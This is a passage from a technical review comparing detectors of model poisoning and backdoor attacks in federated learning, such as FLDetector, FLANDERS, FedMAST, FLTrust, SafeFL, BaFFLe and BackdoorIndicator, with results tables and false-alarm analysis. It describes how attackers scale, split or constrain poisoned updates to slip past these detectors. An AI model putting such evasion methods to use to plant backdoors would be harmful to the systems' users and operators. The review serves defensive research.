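Zhang and colleagues combined each of four attacks with plain averaging, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The first attack was untargeted and used the most damaging update it could compute. The other three planted backdoors. The Scaling Attack multiplied poisoned updates by 100, the Distributed Backdoor Attack split the trigger among groups of attackers, and A Little Is Enough kept poisoned updates within a range that robust aggregation tolerates.

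FLDetector missed no malicious client in any of the 16 combinations, and its false positive rate was zero in twelve of them. Under plain averaging, the rate was 0.20 for the Scaling Attack, 0.11 for the Distributed Backdoor Attack and 0.10 for A Little Is Enough. Under the trimmed mean, it was 0.03 for the Scaling Attack. At a rate of 0.20, the server removes about 43 of the 216 honest writers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that robust aggregation helps because the server estimates the curvature from merged updates, which attackers distort more under plain averaging.

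They also tested a version without the curvature term. The table gives detection accuracy on FEMNIST with the term and then without it.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 1.00 / 0.51 | 1.00 / 0.34 | 1.00 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.67 |
| Scaling | 0.85 / 0.07 | 1.00 / 0.42 | 0.98 / 0.91 | 1.00 / 0.96 |
| Distributed backdoor | 0.92 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
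| A Little Is Enough | 0.93 / 0.49 | 1.00 / 0.47 | 1.00 / 0.23 | 1.00 / 0.26 |

A detector that flagged no clients would score 0.72 here, and the version without the curvature term scored lower in 11 of the 16 cases. The term mattered less on CIFAR-10, where the two versions scored within 0.05 of each other under every merging rule for the Scaling and Distributed Backdoor attacks.

FLDetector also did well on the other datasets, but made more errors. On CIFAR-10, it missed up to 36% of malicious clients and flagged up to 15% of honest ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it flagged up to 22% of honest clients and generally missed no more than 11% of malicious ones. (One entry lists a false negative rate of 1.00, which cannot be right given the accuracy of 0.97 beside it.) In further CIFAR-10 tests, detection accuracy fell once the clients' data varied enough or there were enough attackers.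 Against the A Little Is Enough attack, it began to fall when more than 20 of the 100 clients were attackers.

On MNIST with plain averaging, FLDetector missed about three of the 28 clients carrying out the Scaling Attack, and the attack success rate was still 99.6% after the flagged clients were removed. With median aggregation, a few missed attackers did little harm. On FEMNIST, the untargeted attack had cut the accuracy of the model trained with median aggregation to 14.3%. Removing the flagged clients and retraining raised it to 63.2%, close to the 64.4% reached without an attack.

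Zhang and colleagues also tested Li and colleagues' autoencoder and gave it a large advantage by using the clients' joint training data as its clean data. On FEMNIST, it still missed between 62% and 99% of the clients carrying out the untargeted attack, a far worse result than in Li and colleagues' own tests.

An attacker who knows about FLDetector can add a penalty for deviating from the predicted update. In a test on CIFAR-10, heavier penalties made attackers harder to detect, but the backdoor's success rate stayed low because the constrained updates had less effect.

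### FLANDERS forecasts the whole cohort

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, borrowed a forecasting method from economics. Their detector, FLANDERS, arranges the models that clients return into a matrix Θₜ, with one column per client and one row per parameter. It then assumes that each round's matrix follows from the previous one:

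Θₜ = A · Θₜ₋₁ · B + noise

A describes how parameters influence one another, and B describes how clients' models relate to one another. The server finds the A and B that best fit the last few rounds by alternately fixing one and solving for the other, up to 100 times. It then uses them to forecast the current matrix. A client's anomaly score is the squared distance between its forecast and actual columns, and the server merges models only from the k clients with the lowest scores.

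With a million parameters, A would have a trillion entries, so FLANDERS uses a random sample of 500 parameters. In a revised version of the same paper, *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues report that detection remained perfect with a sample of 100 parameters when 80% of clients were malicious.

If a client attacks twice in a row, its two models may be similar, and the second would then look normal compared with the first. FLANDERS therefore replaces any flagged model in its records with an earlier model from the same client or with the shared model. This also lets a client that stops attacking return to a normal score.

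To test whether honest clients are more predictable, Gabrielli and colleagues followed one honest and one malicious client for 50 rounds on MNIST. They measured how much each model revealed about the client's next one. The honest client was more predictable under all four attacks they tried, and the differences were statistically significant. But with only one client of each kind, the test provides little evidence about how much honest clients differ from one another.

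### FLANDERS against FLDetector

The main comparison used 100 clients with non-IID data, all taking part in 50 rounds, on four image datasets. The four attacks were random noise, the untargeted attack from FLDetector's tests, a version of A Little Is Enough, and AGR Min-Max, which pushes updates as far from honest ones as it can without standing out. Precision and recall (the share of attackers caught) were equal in every test, so one figure covers both. Ranges show the spread across the four datasets.

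| Malicious clients | Attack | FLDetector | FLANDERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Random noise | 0.20–0.21 | 1.00 |
| 20% | A Little Is Enough | 0.18–0.22 | 1.00 |
| 20% | Untargeted, as in FLDetector's tests | 0.20–0.22 | 0.13–1.00 |
| 20% | AGR Min-Max | 0.19–0.21 | 1.00 |
| 80% | All four | 0.79–0.80 | 1.00 |

Precision equals recall because Gabrielli and colleagues set how many clients both detectors kept. With 20 attackers, each detector had to flag exactly 20 clients, so it missed one attacker for every honest client it flagged. Flagging the same number of clients at random would give precision and recall of about 0.20 with 20 attackers and 0.80 with 80. FLDetector did no better than chance in either case, so its higher figure at 80% is not an improvement.

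FLANDERS did worse than chance in two tests. Against the untargeted attack on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures), it flagged only 13% of attackers but about 22% of honest clients. Results from a smaller MNIST test with ten clients suggest that these attackers' anomaly scores were too close to those of honest clients. The attackers averaged 0.64 and honest clients 0.54. When attackers sent random noise instead, they averaged 211, compared with 1.2 for honest clients.

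FLDetector failed here against an attack it had caught perfectly on FEMNIST. Gabrielli and colleagues object that it assumes the same clients are malicious in every round. Their simulation chose new malicious clients at random each round, and they set FLDetector's window to 20 rounds. With 20% of clients malicious, a typical client attacks in about four of any 20 rounds, so all clients end up with similar average scores. Gabrielli and colleagues also argue that one curvature estimate for all clients works badly when the clients' data differ widely.

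The first objection is sound, since an attacker can compromise an honest client at any time. But the simulation is extreme, because real attackers are unlikely to lose control of most of their clients after every round and gain others. The comparison shows that FLDetector fails when the set of compromised clients changes constantly, but leaves open whether FLANDERS is better at catching a hospital that stays compromised.

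Gabrielli and colleagues also say that FLANDERS doesn't need to know in advance how many clients are malicious. It could use a cut-off on the score instead of a fixed number, but they supplied the number in these tests. If they did the same when no clients were malicious, FLANDERS would keep every client, so their attack-free test can't be used to measure how often it would raise false alarms.

FLANDERS also depends on keeping its sample of parameters secret. In a test with 20 clients, five of them malicious, attackers who knew the sample sent the values the forecasting method would predict. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 10% with FLANDERS and 25% with plain averaging, probably because the filter kept the malicious models and removed honest ones. Attackers who had to guess the sample did little damage.

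### Moving averages and reported losses

For STAR-FL's second check, Tabassum and Wu use a simpler forecast of a client's update, a moving average of its past updates that gives older ones less weight. They measure the cosine similarity between the forecast and the actual update, cluster the clients by this similarity, and flag the smaller cluster. In their tests, attackers poisoned their data only every third round, which makes an attacker inconsistent with its own history. An attacker that poisons its data every round would be more consistent, so catching it would depend more on STAR-FL's comparison within the round.

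The server can also ignore the updates and watch only the loss that each client reports. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* calls this method FL-LTD. After each round, the server computes the relative change in a client's loss ℓ:

change = |ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁| / ℓₜ₋₁

The server flags a client if its loss changes by more than an upper threshold, measured as a percentage of the previous value. A fall from 0.50 to 0.48 is a change of 4%, and a jump from 0.50 to 1.50 is a change of 200%. The server also flags a client whose loss stays high and barely changes, since that client may not be training. A flag sets a counter that falls by one in each normal round, and the server gives the client's updates less weight until the counter reaches zero.

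The evidence for FL-LTD is thin. The test had five clients, 20 rounds and one attacker, which falsified its reported loss. Final accuracy was 84% with FL-LTD and 41% with plain averaging. But plain averaging doesn't use reported losses, so a false report alone could not have lowered its accuracy, and the paper describes no other tampering. FL-LTD also relies on the loss the attacker reports, so a client that sends a poisoned update with a believable loss would escape detection.

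### FedMAST combines several kinds of evidence

An attacker who knows what a detector measures can keep that measurement normal. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) expect that hiding one trace of a backdoor tends to make another more visible, so their detector, FedMAST, gathers four main kinds of evidence.

- **Structure within the round.** The server computes 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and how much of the change falls in the last layer. It measures how far each feature lies from the cohort's median.
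- **Pairs of features.** Four pairs get a joint score, √(a² + b²), where a and b are the two deviations. One pair combines distance from past updates with the size of the change in a late layer. It can expose an attacker who keeps the whole update small but concentrates the change there.
- **Accepted history.** The server compares the same 22 features with those of updates it accepted earlier. This baseline pools all clients, so it doesn't compare a client with its own past.
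- **Spectral drift.** For three of the model's layers, the server measures whether a client's change is spread over many independent directions or concentrated in a few. It keeps a moving average of this measure for each client.

The server flags a client when at least two of the first three kinds of score exceed their cut-offs. Each cut-off is the median score plus three times a median-based measure of spread. One extreme update hardly changes either number, so FedMAST avoids the problem that makes three-sigma rules fail in small cohorts.

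Spectral drift alone can flag a client, but only after the client has appeared five times. The moving average keeps the sign of each deviation, so consistent deviations persist and random ones largely cancel out. If a client scores +0.6 every time, its average stays at 0.6, which is above the 0.5 minimum for a flag. If its score switches between +0.6 and −0.6, its average ends up alternating between about +0.1 and −0.1.

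The cut-off for drift is the 85th percentile among eligible clients, or 0.5 if that is higher. About 15% of eligible clients are therefore above the percentile even without an attack, and they avoid a flag only if their drift does not exceed 0.5. An honest client with unusual data may also drift steadily in one direction. Across six attacks on CIFAR-10, FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates.

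Subramanian and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Spectral drift was essential against an attack that aligns its updates with honest ones layer by layer. The full system rejected 99.7% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded 1.2% of the time. Without drift, the system rejected 30%, and the attack succeeded 24% of the time. Measuring the same features in each round without accumulating them raised the share rejected only to 35%, so the history helped.

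The results were reversed against 3DFed, an attack that coordinates several malicious clients and uses decoys. Drift flagged no malicious updates, while each of the other three kinds of evidence exceeded its cut-off every time. Accepted history also prevented false alarms. When Subramanian and colleagues removed it in a test against the Distributed Backdoor Attack, the server still rejected every malicious update, but the share of honest updates it rejected rose from zero to 9.1%.

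FedMAST also protects its records from contamination. It adds only low-scoring updates to the baseline, and none from rounds it flags as suspicious. The main experiments gave it an advantage, however, by loading 50 rounds of attack-free history before training began. Subramanian and colleagues built an attack to evade FedMAST's structural checks, and the server rejected all the attack's updates. They did not test an attacker who directly optimises against the drift record.

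### What the server has to store

| Method | Kept for each client | Kept for the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| FLDetector | Its last full update and ten recent distances | Changes in the model and merged update over ten rounds |
| FLANDERS | 500 sampled parameters from each of the last few rounds | The matrices A and B |
| STAR-FL | A moving average of its updates | Nothing further for this check |
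| FL-LTD | Its last loss and a counter | Fixed thresholds |
| FedMAST | Its drift, its number of appearances, and five features over up to 15 appearances | Feature statistics from accepted updates |

Zhang and colleagues count only the system-wide history when they describe FLDetector's storage, but the prediction also needs each client's previous update. For a model with 1.2 million parameters at four bytes each, that update takes 4.8 megabytes per client. Ten hospitals would need 48 megabytes, while a million phones would need 4.8 terabytes. FLANDERS stores about two kilobytes per client for each round it keeps, and FedMAST's record would take less than a kilobyte per client.

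Storage also affects privacy. Gabrielli and colleagues warn that a curious server could infer something about each client's data from the models it collects for FLANDERS. A loss and a counter reveal much less. But all these methods require the server to recognise returning clients, so clients can't be fully anonymous. FedMAST uses a stable pseudonym for each client.

### Clients that appear rarely or for the first time

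*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) proves that checks on individual clients' histories fail when clients take part too rarely. Suppose that each client joins a round with probability q, independently of other rounds, and the detector needs m observations of a client within T rounds. The number of observations per client follows a binomial distribution with mean qT. If qT is well below m, most malicious clients take part too few times for the detector to judge them. The server can only wait longer or select each client more often.

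The table applies this to 1,000 rounds. A client must appear at least twice before its behaviour can be compared with its past, and five times before FedMAST can use spectral drift.

| Clients per round | Average appearances | At least two | At least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 100 | nearly certain | nearly certain |
| 1,000 of 100,000 | 10 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 1,000 of 1 million | 1 | 26% | 0.4% |
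| 1,000 of 10 million | 0.1 | 0.5% | less than one in a million |

FLANDERS needs clients to take part even more regularly. The version that Gabrielli and colleagues tested makes a forecast for a client only if that client also took part in the previous round. If the server picks 1,000 of 100,000 clients at random each round, only about 1% of those picked will have a forecast. FLDetector, as published, assumes that every client takes part in every round.

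For a client without a usable history, FLANDERS measures the distance between the client's model and the current shared model, which is the length of the client's update. A sign-flipped update of normal length would pass this test. The server also ranks these lengths together with the forecast errors of returning clients, although the two measure different things. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that FLANDERS loses its advantage over simpler methods when clients rarely return, and they recommend it for groups of tens to hundreds of clients.

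FedMAST degrades more gradually, because its three voting checks need no record of the individual client. Those checks apply to a new client from its first appearance, but spectral drift can't flag it until its fifth. An attacker could avoid the drift check by returning under a new pseudonym before then. Subramanian and colleagues leave this tactic for future tests. Preventing this tactic requires some control over who can register, which is easier in a group of known hospitals than among millions of phones.

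## Can the server test what an update does to the model?

The methods so far compare an update's values with other clients' updates or with the same client's earlier ones. A server can also apply the update and test how the resulting model behaves. This needs no record of the client, so it works even for a phone that takes part only once, and some versions don't require most clients to be honest. But most versions need test data, which the server in federated learning normally doesn't have.

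### FLTrust: a reference update from the server's own data

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server 100 clean, labelled examples. In each round, the server trains the current model on them just as a client would. The resulting update, g₀, shows roughly what an honest update should do. Each client's update gᵢ then gets a trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

The server rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, using the trust scores as weights:

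g = Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ / Σᵢ TSᵢ

Suppose the server's update g₀ is (1.0, 0.8) and the clients are the seven from the earlier example. The five honest clients all score at least 0.97. Client F, which sent (4.0, 4.0), scores 0.99, but rescaling shrinks its update to (0.91, 0.91). Client G, which flipped its signs, has a cosine of −0.99, so its trust score is zero. The merged update is (0.88, 0.93). The server compares each client only with g₀, so honest clients would score the same if G had ten accomplices.

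On CIFAR-10, with 20 of 100 clients malicious, FLTrust's error rate was 18% without an attack and at most 20% under five different attacks. Plain averaging's was 16% without an attack and up to 90% with one, which is no better than guessing among ten classes. Backdoors succeeded at most 3% of the time under FLTrust on all six datasets that Cao and colleagues tried. They also designed an attack against FLTrust that used full knowledge of the system, and found that it did little damage on any dataset when up to 40% of clients were malicious.

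The server still needs the clients' updates. On MNIST with non-IID clients, training only on the server's own examples gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for FLTrust.

FLTrust weights clients rather than flagging them, but a trust score of zero has the same effect as a flag. Dou and colleagues treat it as one when they compare detectors. An honest client whose data pull the model in an unusual direction can therefore lose its influence in every round.

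### When the server's data do not resemble the clients'

Cao and colleagues tested this by drawing more and more of the server's 100 examples from a single class. The table gives the final model's error rate under the attack they designed against FLTrust.

| Server's examples from one class | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 18% | 20% | 5% | 6% |
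| 40% | 18% | 27% | 6% | 8% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% | 8% | 13% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% | 11% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 90% |

Moderate imbalance does little harm without an attack, so an operator might not notice it. At 60% on CIFAR-10, the error rate without an attack is only three points higher than with balanced data, but under attack it more than triples. At 80%, training fails even when every client is honest. The reference update then mostly trains the model to recognise one class, so the server probably gives less weight to honest updates that train it to recognise the others.

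Cao and colleagues prove that the final model's error is bounded no matter how many clients are malicious. The proof assumes that the data are IID and that the server's examples come from the same distribution as the clients'.

Suitable data is harder to obtain for some tasks than for others. Cao and colleagues note that Google had employees type on its Gboard keyboard to produce clean data for next-word prediction, and anyone can pay people to label digits. But the organiser of a hospital consortium may have no patient records. *GuardFed* (2025) argues that a single server often can't collect a large enough test set, and generates artificial records for tasks that use tabular data. It models each column's distribution and the relationships between columns, then draws new rows from the model. The server still needs some real records to fit the model.

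Valadi and colleagues also object that an attack on FLTrust can concentrate on a few important parameters. Cosine similarity compares whole updates, so a small targeted change barely affects it. If an attacker adds a perpendicular change one-tenth as long to a perfectly aligned update, the cosine falls only from 1 to 0.995.

### Measuring the error of each client's model

The server can use its data more directly by running each client's model on them and measuring the loss. An earlier method, Loss Function-based Rejection, removes the clients with the highest losses. Valadi and colleagues consider it one of the stronger defences, but the operator must decide in advance how many clients to remove.

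The FedVal method weights each client's update by its test results. An update counts for more if the client's model performs well compared with the others, or if it helps with classes on which the shared model is weak. Ten test examples per class were enough for substantial protection, and FedVal withstood attacks in which 80% of the participating clients were malicious.

FedVal also raised accuracy on underrepresented labels from 32% to 53%. A distance-based detector might flag a client with rare data as an outlier, whereas FedVal can reward it for teaching the model something new. This works only if the server's test data include the rare cases. If the server has no pictures taken from high altitude, its tests can't show that the high-flying drone's update is useful.

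### SafeFL builds its own test data

SafeFL, the detector from Dou and colleagues, needs no real data on the server. It works backwards from the shared model's early development to artificial examples that would have produced similar changes:

1. For the first 25 rounds (30 on two of the five datasets), the server sorts the clients' models into groups with k-means. It averages only the largest group and stores each merged model.
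2. It creates 100 artificial examples, each with features and a label.
3. It picks one of the stored models at random, trains it on the artificial examples for 15 steps, and measures the squared distance between the result and the model stored 15 rounds later.
4. It adjusts the examples' features and labels to reduce that distance, then returns to step 3 with another stored model. It repeats this 5,000 to 10,000 times, depending on the dataset.
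5. In every later round, it measures the loss of each client's model on the finished examples.

The artificial examples only have to produce different losses for honest and malicious models, so they need not look like anyone's data. Dou and colleagues offer two ways to separate the losses. One keeps clients whose loss is at or below the median and gives more weight to those with lower losses. The other clusters the losses and keeps the clients in the largest cluster.

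The detection accuracy that Dou and colleagues report for the median version can't come from the rule as published. They acknowledge that this version flags half the clients in every round. With 30 malicious clients among 100, it must flag at least 20 honest ones, so its accuracy can't exceed 80%. Yet they report at least 89% against the untargeted Trim attack, the Scaling Attack and the Distributed Backdoor Attack. Without an attack, the rule would misclassify half the clients, but they report an accuracy of at least 92%.

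The clustering version has no such contradiction. It made no errors against the Distributed Backdoor Attack on CIFAR-10. The next section compares its error rates with those of other detectors.

Both versions are circular, however. The server builds its artificial test data only once, from the first 25 stored models, and only k-means protects those models from attackers. If malicious clients get into the largest group, they influence the models and therefore the test data. A model poisoned in the same way might then have a low loss. K-means may also leave honest clients with unusual data out of the group that determines what counts as normal. The attackers in Dou and colleagues' tests were active from the first round, so the initial clustering evidently worked against those attacks. But an attacker who knew about SafeFL could focus on defeating the clustering in the opening rounds.

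*SecureFed* (Kavuri, Mhatre and colleagues, 2025) also describes a loss test on synthetic data, but its experiment used a standard dataset instead. The experiment ran for three rounds with 20 clients holding IID digit data, so it provides little evidence about whether synthetic data would work.

### FedGuard has clients supply the generators

*FedGuard* (2023) avoids the problem of the opening rounds by generating test data with networks that the clients train. Each client uses its own data to train the shared model and a conditional variational autoencoder, which is like the autoencoder described earlier but also takes a label as input. The client sends the server its model and the decoder half of the autoencoder. Given the label "7" and some random numbers, the decoder produces an artificial picture of a seven. The server uses the decoders to generate a labelled test set, runs every client's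 model on it and leaves those that perform poorly out of the merge.

The server needs no data of its own and can begin checking in the first round. In a test with 100 clients, up to half of them malicious, FedGuard defended the model in cases where other methods failed. The attacks were label flipping, sign flipping, random noise and sending the same value for every parameter.

Most of the extra work falls on the clients, because each one has to train and upload an additional network. Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues (2024) also warn in *FedCAM* that the generated examples could reveal sensitive information about a client's data. Malicious clients supply decoders too, and one that has flipped its labels could send a decoder that generates a three when the server requests an eight, which would make honest models look worse.

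### Why an accuracy test can miss a backdoor

The four attacks used to evaluate FedGuard did not include a backdoor. Backdoors are the hardest attacks for this kind of test to detect, because a backdoored model still does well on ordinary inputs and the server's test data are unlikely to contain a trigger that only the attacker knows.

In Cao and colleagues' tests on non-IID MNIST data, plain averaging had an error rate of 4% without an attack and 2% under the Scaling Attack, even though the backdoor worked every time. If a server had accepted or rejected models by accuracy, the backdoored model would have scored better than the clean one. Cao and colleagues suspect that the error rate fell because the attackers' extra training examples made the data more varied.

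Even if a few test images contain the trigger, the backdoor barely changes overall accuracy. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 test images show a car in front of a striped wall, and the backdoor makes the model classify every such car as a bird. Overall accuracy then falls by at most 0.2 percentage points, well within the normal variation between rounds. If 1,000 of the test images show cars, accuracy on cars falls by up to two percentage points, which is easier to notice.

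FLTrust removes the extra length that a scaled-up backdoor update relies on, but it doesn't check for backdoors specifically, and an update that points in nearly the right direction keeps its weight. SafeFL's artificial examples weren't built to contain the trigger, so the method relies on the backdoor changing the loss on them anyway. Three other methods check for less direct signs: unusual activity inside the model, changes in its errors on individual classes, or an effect on a second task that the server plants.

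### FedCAM examines activations

Two models can give the same answers while processing an image differently. FedCAM, Bellafqira and colleagues' method, therefore records the activations of one hidden layer. The server needs 100 labelled images, which it keeps secret. Before federated training begins, it trains a model on them, saves a copy after each pass through the data, and uses the copies' activations to train a conditional autoencoder. In each round, it proceeds as follows:

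1. It runs the 100 images through every client's model and records the activations in the second-to-last layer.
2. It subtracts the cohort's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the clients' activations.
3. It passes the result through the autoencoder, along with the images' labels, and measures the reconstruction error.
4. It excludes every client whose error is above the round's mean.

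The last step is the same cut-off that Li and colleagues used, so it has the same weakness in clean rounds.

Bellafqira and colleagues tested FedCAM with 1,000 clients, 50 of them per round, and 10% or 30% malicious. The backdoor attack was meant to make the model read an eight as a three when the image contained a white square. FedCAM blocked the backdoor from the start of training, and accuracy stayed at about 90%, close to that of an unattacked model. A similar detector that applies an autoencoder to the models' parameters was less stable and did worse as the number of attackers rose.

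The test was easy, though. The white square covered 13% of the picture, the 100 images came from the dataset's test set, and the clients had IID data. Honest models would also differ more in their activations with non-IID data, a case Bellafqira and colleagues leave to future work.

### BaFFLe lets other clients do the testing

The clients together hold far more varied test data than any server is likely to collect. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses that data without collecting it on the server. The server merges the updates as usual, then ten randomly chosen clients test the merged model on their own data and vote on whether to keep it.

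Each of these validators receives the new model and the last 21 accepted ones. For every class, it calculates how often each model fails to recognise members of the class and how often it wrongly assigns other examples to it. It then calculates how much each rate changed from one model to the next, which gives 20 numbers per round if there are ten classes. The validator treats each round's 20 numbers as a point and uses a standard measure of how isolated the newest point is from its neighbours among earlier rounds. It votes to reject the new model if this point is more isolated than recent accepted ones were on average. If at least five of the ten validators vote to reject, the server returns to the previous model.

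Validators don't need examples that contain the backdoor trigger, and they had none in the tests. Andreina and colleagues expected a newly planted backdoor to also change the model's errors on one or a few classes. An attacker can train the backdoored model to behave normally on the attacker's own data, but can't check how it behaves on everyone else's.

On CIFAR-10, with the clients holding 90% of the data and the server 10%, BaFFLe caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2.1% of clean rounds. When the server did the testing alone, it also caught every attack but rejected 11.4% of clean rounds, although it had about 11 times as much data as the average client. Requiring five votes helps because one client's false alarm isn't enough to reject a round. If ten validators each raised false alarms independently in 11.4% of clean rounds, at least five would do so together in only about 0.3% of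 them. The actual rate was higher, so the validators probably tend to make the same mistakes, or individual clients make more of them than the server does.

Andreina and colleagues also tested attackers who first made sure that the backdoored model would pass the check on their own data. The server alone missed a third of these attacks in two of three data splits, while the server and clients voting together missed none. But the samples were small. The main experiment had three poisoned updates in each of five runs, and a detector that missed 10% of attacks would have about a one-in-five chance of catching all 15.

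The number of past models also matters. On FEMNIST, the check missed every attack when its history covered 10 changes between models and none when it covered 20. Early in training, the shared model changes so quickly that honest rounds look suspicious, so Andreina and colleagues left the check off for about the first 500 rounds when training from scratch. Backdoors planted during that period faded quickly.

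BaFFLe demands a lot from clients, since each validator needs a model history of about 200 megabytes, or roughly 20 with compression. Malicious validators can also vote dishonestly. If as many as half of the honest validators misjudge a poisoned model, the system tolerates at most three malicious clients out of ten.

BaFFLe's validators test only the merged model, so they can reject a round but can't identify which client sent the bad update. A rejection also discards every honest update from that round. Testing each client's model separately would identify the sender, but it would also let malicious validators try to reconstruct the client's training data from the model. In *FLShield* (2023), the server groups similar updates and merges each group into a representative model, which validators then test. Attempts to reconstruct training images from these representative models failed. However,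 grouping updates is difficult with non-IID data.

### BackdoorIndicator plants a test in the model

*BackdoorIndicator* (Li and Dai, 2024) first shows that methods that compare parameters can miss an attacker who trains at a low learning rate. Li and Dai trained a CIFAR-10 model on non-IID data and used FLAME, one such method, to look for a single attacker. FLAME caught every poisoned update when the attacker's learning rate was 0.055, close to the honest clients' 0.05. At 0.01, which keeps the update smaller, it caught none, and the backdoor worked on 83% of triggered images. FLAME flagged between 34% and 44% of honest updates throughout.

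Their alternative exploits a property of backdoors. A model gradually forgets a backdoor once nobody trains it in. But if someone plants a second backdoor with the same target label, the first one lasts longer, even if the triggers are different. The server can therefore plant a harmless backdoor of its own and see which clients keep it alive:

1. The server collects images unlike anything in the clients' task and assigns labels to them.
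2. At the start of each round, it trains the shared model to give those labels, then sends the model out.
3. Honest clients train on ordinary data, so the model tends to forget the planted labels. A client that trains in a backdoor with the same target label helps to preserve them.
4. The server tests each returned model on the planted images and flags any client whose model still gets too many right. The class it remembers is also the likely target of the attack.

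Before testing an update, the server has to correct for batch normalisation, a common component of image models that keeps running statistics of the data passing through it. These statistics shift during a client's training and can hide the update's effect on the model.

BackdoorIndicator works without data resembling the clients', an honest majority or extra work from clients, but the server must see each client's model separately and do some training every round. It looks only for backdoors with a fixed target label, so it isn't designed to catch a client that merely makes the model worse. In Dou and colleagues' tests, it made no errors against the Distributed Backdoor Attack on CIFAR-10, with 30 of 100 clients malicious.

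*Coward* (2025) identifies a source of false alarms. Neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. If an honest client's model classifies most unfamiliar images as birds, it will score well on the planted images that the server labelled as birds, and the server will flag the client for a backdoor that doesn't exist. Planting random labels on unfamiliar images makes this bias worse, so the test itself can cause some false alarms.

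## How often do detectors flag honest clients or miss malicious ones?

Most of the detectors described so far give each update a score and flag the client if the score passes a cut-off. A stricter cut-off catches more attackers but also flags more honest clients. If some honest updates score as more abnormal than some malicious ones, any cut-off will flag an honest client or miss a malicious one.

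### Choosing a cut-off

In an invented example, honest clients' anomaly scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Malicious clients' scores have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation. The last column of the table assumes that one client in 100 is malicious.

| Cut-off | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
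| 1.0 | 16% | 2% | 6% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 16% | 27% |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 31% | 53% |
| 3.0 | 0.1% | 50% | 79% |

At a cut-off of 1.5, about seven flags in eight are wrong. The best cut-off depends on how much harm each type of error does and how common attackers are. If both errors are equally harmful, the best cut-off here is about 3.0, which misses half the attackers. A cut-off of 1.5 is best only if missing an attacker does 99 times as much harm as flagging an honest client, because there are 99 honest clients for every attacker.

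Non-IID data make the cut-off harder to choose because they spread out honest clients' scores. If the standard deviation of those scores rises from 1 to 1.5, a cut-off of 2.0 flags 9% of honest clients instead of 2.3%. Raising the cut-off to 3.0 restores the 2.3% rate, but the detector then misses half the attackers instead of 16%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious clients and flags 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 clients, 100 of them malicious, it flags 95 attackers and 495 honest clients. Only 95 of the 590 flags, or 16%, are right. In general:

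share of flags that are right = p · d / (p · d + (1 − p) · f)

Here p is the malicious share of clients, d is the share of malicious clients that the detector catches, and f is its false positive rate. With d at 95% and f at 5%, the result depends heavily on p:

| Malicious share of clients | Flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 89% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Researchers usually make 10% to 40% of clients malicious in their experiments. Flags therefore look much more reliable in published tests than they would in a system where attackers are rare.

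If one client in 100 is malicious and a detector catches 95% of malicious clients, its false positive rate must be below 1% for half its flags to be right, and about 0.1% for nine in ten to be right. Few experiments are large enough to demonstrate such a low rate. If a detector flags none of 70 honest clients, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 4%, at 95% confidence. Running the test for 1,000 rounds adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same 70 clients return each round with the same data.

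### False alarms when every client is honest

Dou and colleagues compared their detector, SafeFL, with seven others on five image datasets. They used 100 clients for the ten-class datasets CIFAR-10, MNIST and STL-10, 300 for FEMNIST, and 400 for the 200-class Tiny-ImageNet. In the main tests, 30% of clients were malicious and attacked in every round. All clients took part in every round, and the results are averages over all rounds. The data were split moderately unevenly across clients. On the ten-class datasets, about half of each class's examples went to one tenth of the clients.

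They also ran every detector with no attackers, so every flag was a false alarm. The table gives the share of honest clients that each detector did not flag.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Range over the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 0.57 | 0.56–0.65 |
| FLDetector | 0.65 | 0.52–0.68 |
| FedREDefense | 0.78 | 0.74–0.93 |
| FreqFed | 0.81 | 0.81–0.89 |
| FLTrust | 0.82 | 0.75–0.89 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 0.95 | 0.86–0.97 |
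| DeepSight | 1.00 | 0.92–1.00 |
| SafeFL, clustering version | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |

FreqFed looks for unusual patterns in the frequency spectrum of a model's weights. FedREDefense tries to rebuild each client's model from a condensed summary of what the client has learned, and flags the models it rebuilds inaccurately.

On CIFAR-10, FLAME flagged 43% of honest clients and FLDetector flagged 35%. FLAME's rate is within the 34% to 44% range in Li and Dai's tests.

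FLDetector's false alarms matter more because Zhang and colleagues designed it to remove flagged clients and restart training. Dou and colleagues instead used it to flag clients anew each round. An operator who followed the original procedure could lose a large share of honest clients at the first false alarm. Zhang and colleagues' "no attack" accuracy doesn't measure this risk, because it comes from training on the honest clients without the detector.

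False alarms don't fully explain the differences in the final models' accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with no attack, plain averaging reached 85%, compared with 77% for FLDetector and 72% for FLAME. DeepSight reached only 75% even though it flagged no clients, so something else in the method or the test must have lowered its accuracy.

### Two problems with the published figures

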